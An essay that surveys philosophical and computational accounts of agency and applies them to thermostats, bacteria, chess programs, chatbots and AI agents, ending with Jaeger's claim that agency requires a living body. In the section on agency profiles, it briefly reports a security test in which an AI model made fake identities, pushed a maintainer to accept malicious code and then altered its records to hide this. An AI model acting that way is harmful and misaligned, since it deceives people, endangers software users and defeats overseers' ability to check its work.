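Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains the human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. |Bₛ| / |B| is therefore the success rate of random guessing. If 4 out of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 25 per cent of the time, and A has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, though no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. Dr Ingenia may use any present or future method, and the method may fail on most attempts. The data contain no errors. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning,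 and they deliberately made it easy so that the real task could only be harder.

Their proof uses a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of 0s and 1s and y is a single 0 or 1, and it promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that this is intractable. The argument then runs:

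1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to M, as if each x were a situation and each y a human response.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on new pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, with only a small probability of error, which is impossible if that problem is intractable.
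6. So no such method M exists.

The repeated runs matter because M is allowed to fail often, and enough of them will almost certainly include a success.

The conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error. If BPP contained NP, there could be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear. Nearly all computer scientists believe the assumption, so critics challenge other parts of the proof.

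In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto objects to the second step, in which M receives the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction doesn't work.

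The appendix to the paper by van Rooij and colleagues requires the learning method M to succeed on any distribution. The proof can then work, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do. Computer scientists have accepted this since the 1980s, and it isn't specifically about people.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out learning tasks that computers can do. Replacing human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, would leave the mathematics unchanged and "prove" that no computer can learn to label those photographs. Neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

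Networks succeeded with photographs because their design suited images. A convolutional network, for instance, looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Computer scientists call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification matters because developers make additional assumptions whenever they choose a design.

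Van Rooij and colleagues could argue that people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include the patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people may only carry out procedures that are already known or close to known ones, and that written working would make these easier to learn. Some human outputs are unlearnable, such as messages a spy encrypts with a secret random key, because no method can learn to predict the coded text from the original messages. But other people can't predict it either, so a machine could fail at this and still have human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically, showing that an interesting part of it is unlearnable, and taking account of inductive biases.

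Children are also a problem for the theorem, since they learn human behaviour from examples within a few years. The natural explanation is that evolution gave them suitable inductive biases. But Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same biases, so if the proof covered human behaviour, it would apply to children too.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems fail to meet even their low standard and only look human-like because people don't test them rigorously. This is hard to believe of language models, which predict the next word of human writing far better than random guessing would. They could reply that the situations in which models do this are too simple, and that the difficulty appears as n grows. But the theorem describes how the work grows without limit, and does not identify a length at which learning becomes impractical. Human situations, however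 complicated, are finite. The theorem also concerns only whether a machine behaves like a person. A machine could match people's abilities without imitating them, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games.

Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI can be learned. He says it is possible that nobody will ever discover the right inductive biases. Van Rooij's group aimed its theorem largely at people who call AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with the group that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either.

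## What does agency require?

The arguments so far have been about what machines can do. Floridi thinks a chatbot that books a flight has acted, and Jaeger thinks it has not. They could agree about every step of the booking and still disagree about this, because they have different accounts of agency. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many others.

Five systems show how far the accounts differ. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below 20°C and off when the room is warm enough. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards the food. A chess program searches through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. A chatbot answers one message at a time. An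 AI agent might spend three days moving a company's records to a new database, keeping notes and fixing problems as they arise.

### Acting for a reason

Most philosophers of action start from the difference between raising your arm and having it go up because someone pulls it. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that the difference lies in the cause. On what philosophers now call the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if it results in the right way from mental states that make sense of it from your point of view. If you raise your arm in a meeting, those states might be a desire to support a proposal and a belief that raising your arm will count as a vote. The theory also covers things people do by accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, if you turn on a light and this alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is something you did, although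 you only meant to turn on the light.

Davidson's main argument that acting for a reason involves causation is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man might have two reasons to visit his rich aunt: he is fond of her, and she may leave him money. If he goes only because he is fond of her, the difference between the two reasons must be that his fondness caused him to go and the prospect of money did not.

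The condition "in the right way" is difficult to spell out. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. A suitable desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Similarly, a machine's plan to delete a file could overload its memory and cause a crash that deletes the file. So showing that a machine has beliefs and desires, and that they caused its behaviour, would not quite prove that it had acted.

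Elizabeth Anscombe gave a rival account in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. She also held that people know what they are doing "without observation". A woman making tea can say what she is doing, and why, without watching her hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe also thought that nobody can explain action by breaking it down into simpler parts, such as a movement and its mental cause.

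The thermostat and the bacterium are not agents on either account. Davidson later argued that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which rules out the chess program too. Chatbots use language fluently, so the question is whether anything inside them works as a belief or a desire. The Othello network's moves depended on its internal picture of the board, which is some evidence for beliefs. Whether language models have anything like desires is more doubtful. On Anscombe's account, it also matters how a system knows its own reasons. An AI agent can say why it deleted a table, but it might be inferring a plausible reason from the record of its actions, as an outsider would.

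### Siding with one's own desires

A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that desires about desires distinguish persons from other agents. A dog has desires and acts on them, but a person can also side with one desire against another. David Velleman concluded that the standard theory of action leaves the agent out. He argued that if I can disown the desires that move me, then being moved by them doesn't show that I took part.

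Michael Bratman emphasises plans. Someone who decides in January to spend June in Rome can stop comparing destinations, book a flight and turn down invitations that conflict with the trip. Bratman thinks people also have policies about which desires to count as reasons, such as never letting anger decide how to treat their children. He thinks these policies can represent the person's own standpoint in a way that a passing desire cannot, because they connect the person's decisions over many years.

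Alfred Mele replied to Velleman that the standard theory explains what it is to act intentionally, and was never meant to explain the most refined kinds of human action. This seems right. A dog that fetches a ball has acted, even if it has no attitude towards its own desires. So if an AI agent doesn't reflect on its goals, it isn't a person in Frankfurt's sense, but it may still act. The AI agent moving the database even has part of what Bratman describes, because it writes a plan on the first day and uses it on the third to rule out steps that would conflict with it, though this isn't evidence that it cares which goals it has.

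### The best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them makes its behaviour "usefully and voluminously predictable". He called treating a system this way the intentional stance. For example, predicting a chess program's next move by tracing the electricity in its chips is hopeless, and working through its code is very slow. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. The main reason to agree with Dennett is that people are made of cells that understand nothing, so our agency can't depend on some extra ingredient that machines lack.

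Critics object that Dennett's test makes agency depend on the observer. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes in 1944, most viewers described the shapes as if they had wants and intentions. Dennett can answer that his test also requires such descriptions to predict behavior successfully. But even a thermostat passes, if only just, because we can predict what it will do by assuming that it "wants" the room to be at 20°C and "believes" that the room is too cold.

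List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats a successful explanation in terms of agency as evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as the definition of agency. He compares this to gravity, which we believe in because theories that assume it explain so much. He also requires the explanation to be clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation works just as well and is simpler.

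List is mainly interested in free will, for which he sets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

A computer that follows fixed rules seems to have no alternative possibilities, since its exact state determines what it does next. List answers that this is true at the level of circuits but may be false at the level of beliefs and goals. Suppose that M is the description "wants to fix the bug and knows two ways to do it", and that two exact states of the computer, s₁ and s₂, both fit it. If

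s₁ → first fix, s₂ → second fix

then each exact state has only one outcome, but M leaves both outcomes open. A sceptic could say that M leaves both open only because it omits the details. List's reply is that people are in the same position if physics is deterministic, and that we still explain what they do by the options they had.

Causal control is easier to test. A belief or goal controls an action only if the system would not act that way without it, and would still act that way in similar circumstances with it. Researchers can in principle check this by changing the relevant state inside a machine and observing how the machine acts.

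List also denies that a chess computer is an agent, because one can describe it as a fixed function from positions to moves. This is less convincing than his treatment of the thermostat. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write the function out, and the obvious summary is that the program picks the move with the best score. This reintroduces a goal, as he acknowledges in a footnote. By his own standard, a strong chess program might be an agent with very narrow interests.

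He is more open to agency in complex AI systems, though he doesn't claim that any current system has free will. He thinks a chatbot that acts only when prompted could still be an agent while it is answering, as a hibernating animal is still an agent though its agency is dormant. The case for the AI agent is stronger, because three days of its work would be very hard to explain without mentioning its task and what it had found out.

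### Norms of one's own

All these accounts take human action as their model. Pacherie observes in *Agency* (2026) that this makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde started with single cells instead. They set three conditions for agency, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

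Individuality means that the system itself determines where it ends and its environment begins. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, builds and repairs its own membrane, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require it to supply the energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. What matters is that it changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. In slightly simplified notation,

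dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, as when a diver and the air push against each other. The asymmetry comes from p, the part of Q that the system can change at certain moments. When a diver jumps off a cliff, she uses her muscles to change her conditions from solid ground to free fall. Someone who slips off the same cliff falls in nearly the same way, but hasn't acted because she didn't make that change herself.

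Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. For a bacterium, that standard is survival, and it will die if it fails to find food. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but serve no goal, so they are not actions. The bacterium meets all three conditions. A kitten whose mother is warming it does not, because the mother does the warming, even though the kitten benefits by its own standard.

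The thermostat fails the conditions because a factory built it and a householder chose the temperature. The chess program, the chatbot and the AI agent fail for similar reasons. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the conditions to current language models and concluded that the models are not agents.

It is less clear whether any machine could qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the definition to require a metabolism, which would exclude at least the artificial systems we know. But Barandiaran and colleagues say the organisation they have in mind is "not restricted to living organisms", and they hoped to help researchers build artificial agents.

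### Agency at a chosen level of description

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders wanted to discuss the harm software can do without first settling whether software has a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system and its environment can act on each other. An autonomous system can change its state without an external trigger. An adaptable system can change its operating rules as a result of its interactions, so it appears to learn.

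Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of description, meaning the features an observer chooses to track. A program that learns noughts and crosses looks adaptable to someone who watches it play a hundred games. Someone who reads the code sees that it follows the same learning rule throughout, so at that level it is not adaptable.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier objects that this notion of an agent is too broad to explain anything, since Floridi and Sanders accept that their opening definition doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake. This is a little unfair, because they added the three criteria to narrow that definition, and an earthquake fails them because it doesn't learn. The broad sense of "agent" is also the older one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the word in English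 to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter.

Her worry applies better to levels of description. If an observer doesn't track the temperature of the room, the thermostat seems to switch on and off spontaneously, so it is autonomous at that level. Floridi and Sanders need a way to say which levels are sensible, or almost anything could qualify as an agent.

van Lier prefers a narrower idea from the philosopher Helen Steward, that an agent is something that things can be "up to". A hungry animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast. van Lier leaves open whether language models can settle anything in this sense, since they might need to be able to act unprompted or to choose not to answer. She also argues that a chatbot writes only in collaboration with a user who supplies the prompt and judges the result, and who does understand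 the text. This was a fair description of chatbots in 2023. It fits an AI agent less well, because nobody prompts each step of its three days' work, though somebody did choose the task.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Some machine-learning researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a formal test. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

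Roughly, if M is the way in which actions lead to outcomes and π(M) is how the system behaves once it can take M into account, the system is an agent when

π(M) ≠ π(M′)

for some change from M to M′ that matters to its goal. Kenton and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram, in which an arrow from M to the system's way of choosing marks an agent. In principle, researchers can find out whether the arrow is there by experiment. The test captures the common idea that agents do things for the sake of the results.

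If swimming straight and tumbling swapped their effects, the bacterium would probably carry on with its old routine and miss its food. Natural selection might correct this in its descendants, but then the agent would be the whole lineage. The AI agent does better because, if its "delete" command started moving files to an archive, it could read the output, notice the difference and change its plan.

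Kenton and colleagues expected most trained systems to fail, because a system with fixed weights would need retraining before it could respond to such a change. Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to new information in their input without any change to their weights. One can say that the model has changed how it chooses, or that it has had one very flexible way of choosing all along.

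David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that choices like this are unavoidable. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, much as speed does. Someone has to decide where the system ends, which events count as causes, what counts as adapting and which goals are worth considering. Without some restriction on goals, even a stone could be said to achieve the goal of lying still. Claims about agency can still be factual, just as it is a fact that a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track.

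Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a cell repairs its membrane whatever frame anyone chooses. Abel and colleagues could accept this and still ask why repairing a membrane should be the criterion for agency.

### Profiles instead of verdicts

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree and rate systems on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start itself when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a limited kind. The goals of today's AI agents mostly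 come from people, they say, but they don't think agency in general requires goals to come from people.

Other profiles use different scales. According to Fourie, the philosopher Leonard Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, use only preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, so that regulators could measure agency separately from intelligence. They propose reading these properties from a model's internal activity and turning them up or down with "agency sliders", but haven't yet tested the idea.

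A profile doesn't establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Fourie describes a security test in which, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The model would score high for planning and persistence, but a court would still have to decide who was liable.

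Fourie therefore classifies agency by type instead of degree. It can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation has collective, legal, non-human agency, which hardly anyone objects to. An AI system that was liable for its own actions would have individual, legal, non-human agency, which is controversial. The comparison is useful because corporations can legally sign contracts and be sued without anyone deciding whether they have minds.

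### Five systems compared

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Chatbot | AI agent running for days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No | No | No | Only if it has beliefs and desires | Only if it has beliefs and desires |
| Anscombe | No | No | No | Only if it knows its own reasons | Only if it knows its own reasons |
| Frankfurt and Bratman (reflective agency) | No | No | No | Doubtful | Plans, but may not care about its goals |
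| Dennett | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List (intentional agency) | No | Probably not | No, though his test may allow it | Possibly, while answering | Probably |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | Not at the usual level | Yes | Only if it learns | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Probably not | Only if it can take in new rules | Arguably | Arguably |
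| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Chai and Railton | Very little | A little | Some, within chess | Some | The most of the four machines |

Few of these writers discuss all five systems, so most of the verdicts come from applying their conditions for agency. List himself says that the thermostat and the chess computer are not agents, and Kenton and colleagues say the same of the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent, and Floridi counts chatbots as agents.

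### Facts about machines and the meaning of a word

We can test whether a disagreement is about the word "agency" by asking whether it would remain if everyone knew exactly how the system worked. Everyone knows how a thermostat works, yet Dennett's account counts it as an agent and Davidson's does not, so no experiment could settle the question. Similarly, Davidson could agree with Barandiaran and colleagues that a bacterium keeps itself alive by swimming towards food, and they don't claim that it has beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a sensible compromise, separating intentional agency from a more basic kind that needs no mental representations. Both accounts could then be right about the bacterium, which would have only the basic kind.

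Disagreements about chatbots and AI agents are partly factual. Researchers can investigate whether a model contains states that work as beliefs and goals, and whether altering those states changes its actions. They can also test whether it accurately explains what caused its actions, and whether it changes its methods when its tools start behaving differently. The results could change whether a system counts as an agent on the accounts of Davidson, Anscombe, List and Kenton's group, but would matter little on the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, which depends on whether the system maintains itself.

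Other disagreements are about what beliefs and goals are. They would remain even if everyone knew exactly how an AI system worked and stopped using the word "agent". Dennett and his critics could make identical predictions about an AI agent and still disagree about whether it really believed anything. People could also agree that an engineer gave a system its goal but disagree about whether the goal could become the system's own.

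The choice of word also has practical effects. Van Lier (2023) points out in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* that we don't blame dogs for what they do but still leash them, because we expect them to act in certain ways. Calling an AI system an agent could encourage similar precautions. It could also help a company blame the system for damage that the company's staff should have prevented.

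Which account of agency is most useful depends on the purpose. A hospital about to give an AI agent access to its records needs to know how independently the agent can act and how persistently it pursues a task. A profile like Chai and Railton's would help, while whether the agent produces its own membrane is irrelevant for this purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the agent deserves blame would learn more from Frankfurt's account.

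Jaeger and Floridi's disagreement about the flight booking is therefore largely about the word "agency", which Jaeger, unlike Floridi, reserves for things that make and maintain themselves. But Jaeger also claims that systems without this living organisation will never be able to do some of the things that people do, and whether that is true doesn't depend on how anyone defines "agency".

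## Does agency require a living body?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that agency requires a living body, or at least a kind of organisation that only living things have so far. He describes three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms make themselves, which gives them goals that nobody assigned. Their code and their physical parts produce each other, whereas a computer's software and hardware are separate. Most problems they face are vague, while an algorithm works only on problems that someone has already defined. He concludes that AI systems are tools that act on people's behalf, and that engineers should stop calling them agents.

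### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-making". It means the process by which a living thing continuously produces its own parts. Jaeger explains it with a single free-living cell, which depends on three processes:

1. Synthesis. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
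2. Internal milieu. A new protein is a loose chain that works only after it folds into the right shape, and it folds properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition.
3. Transport. Proteins in the cell's membrane let nutrients in and waste out, which keeps that composition steady.

Each process needs the other two. Without transport, synthesis runs out of nutrients and the milieu deteriorates. Without a suitable milieu, the proteins that carry out synthesis and transport don't fold. Without synthesis, the cell soon has no working proteins or membrane.

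Theorists call this arrangement organisational closure. Its elements are constraints, which steer a process but come out of it more or less unchanged. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. According to *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), the constraints in an organism depend on and help maintain one another. A candle flame, by contrast, keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it doesn't make its own wick.

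Jaeger derives goals from closure. A cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart, so its first goal is to stay alive. Having this goal doesn't require a mind. A bacterium swims towards food because it has a mechanism that helped its ancestors survive. An algorithm, by contrast, does nothing to stay in existence. A program can sit on a disk for ten years and run as well as before when someone loads it.

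### Can a computer simulate closure?

Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate autopoiesis. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe did so in 1974, with a program in which simulated particles formed a membrane around a catalyst and repaired the membrane when it broke. But Jaeger says any such simulation must be incomplete, relying on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed in *Life Itself* (1991) to have proved that no computer can simulate an organism.

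Rosen reduced an organism to three functions. Metabolism, f, turns materials A from the environment into the cell's network of reactions, B. Repair, Φ, uses B to rebuild f. Something must also rebuild Φ, and to avoid adding new functions for ever, Rosen gave this job to B:

B = f(A)
f = Φ(B)
Φ = B(f)

Rosen argued that a living system makes every component that carries out its processes, and that a computer model can't capture this because it has to describe each component separately. Metabolism carries out the process in one equation and is the product in another, so the modeller must represent it as two separate components. The modeller must then explain what produces each of them, which raises the same problem again, without end.

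Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, conclude that Rosen's proof is wrong and that some of its central notions are ill defined. For example, Rosen draws diagrams of which parts make which, but never explains in general how to derive such a diagram from a full description of a system's states, so it is hard to say what the full description would leave out. Rosen's defenders, such as A. H. Louie, reject this criticism. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) wrote that nobody had yet produced a convincing living system inside a computer, or a rigorous argument that it couldn't be done.

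Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, took a more direct approach and solved the equations. Combining all three gives

f = ((f A) f)(f A)

where two terms side by side mean that the first takes the second as its input. It looks odd for f to take itself as input. But in the lambda calculus, the notation for functions behind the programming language Lisp, any function can do this. A standard operator called Y then solves every equation of the form f = G(f), including this one. The result amounts to three programs in a circle, each of which writes the next. Rosen's endless regress becomes an ordinary loop.

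This is a good reply to Rosen, because a computer can run anything written in the lambda calculus. But it is only an existence proof, and Mossio and colleagues admit that their solution needn't resemble any real metabolism. They suspect that a complete model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the turbulent chemistry inside a cell. They also concede to Rosen that although the three programs write one another, none of them builds the processor that runs them all.

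### Code that builds its own reader

Jaeger's second difference is that the code in a cell helps build the machinery that reads it, whereas nothing in a chess program produces the processor that runs it. Groups of three DNA letters stand for the amino acids that make up proteins, and the machinery that reads DNA contains many proteins that are themselves encoded in DNA. DNA doesn't contain everything a cell needs, however, because how a protein folds depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger thinks putting the software in a robot wouldn't change this, because people would still have to supply the sensors and motors.

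Beyond a simulation, he wants a machine that makes its own body for its own purposes. He thinks this would take a new kind of computer and much more adaptable materials. One of the closest existing technologies he cites is a chip that lets software rearrange its circuits, within limits the manufacturer sets.

It is less clear why agency should require a living body. A simulated calculator gives real answers, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Agency seems to be like calculation in at least one respect, since an AI agent that deletes a file really deletes it. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) distinguishes a system that is a computer from one that a computer can model. The mechanical governor on an early steam engine wasn't calculating anything, but an algorithm could do the same job, if less well. Jaeger is right that an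 organism needn't be a computer, but it doesn't follow that a computer can't do what an organism does.

A hypothetical AI system could run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depended on, and use them to replace its worn-out parts. It would have organisational closure without any living cells. Its software would still be separate from its hardware, and it could move a company's records to a new database exactly as an AI agent in a rented data centre would. If Jaeger counted this system as an agent, agency would require self-maintenance but not a living body. Otherwise, he would have to explain why the separation of software from hardware matters even in a system with organisational closure. No such system exists, so today's AI agents fail his test either way.

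### Did evolution give organisms their goals?

Jaeger says of an organism's drive to stay alive that "nobody told it to do so". But evolution shaped that drive much as training shapes a model's goal, and neither the organism nor the model chose its goal. Bacteria that swam towards food left more descendants, and training similarly strengthens the weights that lead to rewarded answers.

Unlike evolution, developers have purposes, but an animal can have goals of its own even when those goals came from people. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie that rounds up children in a park is plainly doing what it wants. Jaeger also predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory, so he must think that something made by people could have its own goals.

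A better answer for Jaeger is that goals depend on how a system works now, whatever its history. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define the functions of an organism's parts by their role in closure. On this view, a heart's function is to pump because pumping keeps alive the body that maintains the heart. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a bacterium from chemicals, the copy would have no ancestors, but finding food would matter to it as much as to the original. A language model's good answers do not maintain its weights in this way. At most they help indirectly, because companies keep the models that customers like, as they do with other products, such as kettles.

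This answer preserves the difference between organisms and trained models, but the argument now depends on whether a system must maintain itself for its goals to be its own, rather than on whether people supplied those goals.

### Is self-maintenance essential, or only where agency began?

People pursue many goals that don't help them survive, and some that threaten their survival. A hunger striker, for example, refuses food for a political cause. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as a tragic exception. That may explain how self-sacrifice evolved, but the hunger striker isn't trying to benefit her relatives, and her political goal is as much her own as her wish to eat.

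Self-maintenance may be how agency began rather than something agency requires. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before any of their descendants flew, but a wing doesn't have to be warm. The gods of Greek myth scheme constantly, and readers easily understand them as agents even though they can't die. This doesn't show that such beings could exist, but it does suggest that mortality isn't part of what we ordinarily mean by agency.

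Enactive philosophers, who explain the mind through the activity of self-maintaining beings, have a reply to the example of the hunger striker. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran argue that habits maintain themselves too. A smoker's habit leads to another cigarette, which strengthens the habit. A person's commitments can support one another in the same way and set standards of their own, even when acting on them harms the body.

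This is more convincing than deriving every goal from survival, but it also makes metabolism less important. A machine might qualify if its ways of acting kept one another going. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe a simple example that Varela used, called Bittorio, a ring of simulated cells that switches between stable patterns when it meets certain sequences of outside events. Varela and his co-authors called it autonomous, although they did not think it had meaningful experiences. So the tradition Jaeger draws on doesn't always restrict autonomy to living things.

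### Picking out what matters

Jaeger's third difference concerns the relevance problem, which is how to pick out what matters in a situation before applying any rule to it. He borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, because the pieces, the moves and the winning positions are all known in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger argues that an algorithm can't do this, because searching for the relevant facts requires knowing where to search, which in turn requires knowing what is relevant.

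Dennett illustrated a version of the problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and blows up the robot. The second robot considers the side effects of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still picking out thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

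Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people don't need rules to tell which facts matter, because they are always in a situation already, with bodies, needs and a culture that make some things stand out. Someone who bets on a horse usually considers its age, past results and jockey, but the race could also be decided by the fact that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. No programmer can list every such fact, and a rule about when a fact matters needs another rule about when to apply it, and so on. Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks don't need explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as we do without bodies and needs like ours.

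In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman applied the idea to finding new uses for objects. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its sharp corners can crack a coconut. They argue that no list of an object's uses is complete and that nobody can deduce one use from another. A program that starts with a fixed list could therefore never discover a new use.

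Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that whether a fact is relevant depends on the situation, just as whether a trait improves evolutionary fitness depends on the environment. They think organisms find out what is relevant by playing competing strategies against each other, while their goals, actions and opportunities keep changing one another. In their view, no algorithm can fully capture this process, and a system that wants nothing can't find anything relevant. A blog review of the paper objects that their idea of computation is too narrow, and suggests that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it can do more than any Turing machine. This objection doesn't support the case for agency in current AI, all of which runs on ordinary computers.

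### Do language models face the relevance problem?

Dreyfus's argument worked well against the programs of his day, which stored facts as explicit statements and searched through them. A language model works differently. As it processes each token, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a score, s, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

The sum includes every token in the model's context, and tokens with higher weights influence the result more. Because the scores depend on the surrounding text, the interpretation of "bank" can depend on "river" in one sentence and "loan" in another. Nobody wrote a rule about which words matter, so there is no regress of rules.

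A bacterium avoids the regress in much the same way. It has receptors for some chemicals and not others, and Jaeger counts this as dealing with the relevance problem. It would be strange to count an evolved filter but not a trained one, unless the bacterium's stake in the outcome justifies treating them differently.

Jaeger could say that a language model still operates in a small world, because its inputs all come from a fixed vocabulary. But a fixed set of symbols can describe vague problems, as English does with only 26 letters. If a manager asks for a report to be "better for the board", the request doesn't specify whether the board wants a shorter report or more positive news. The model may respond with a sensible interpretation or a clarifying question.

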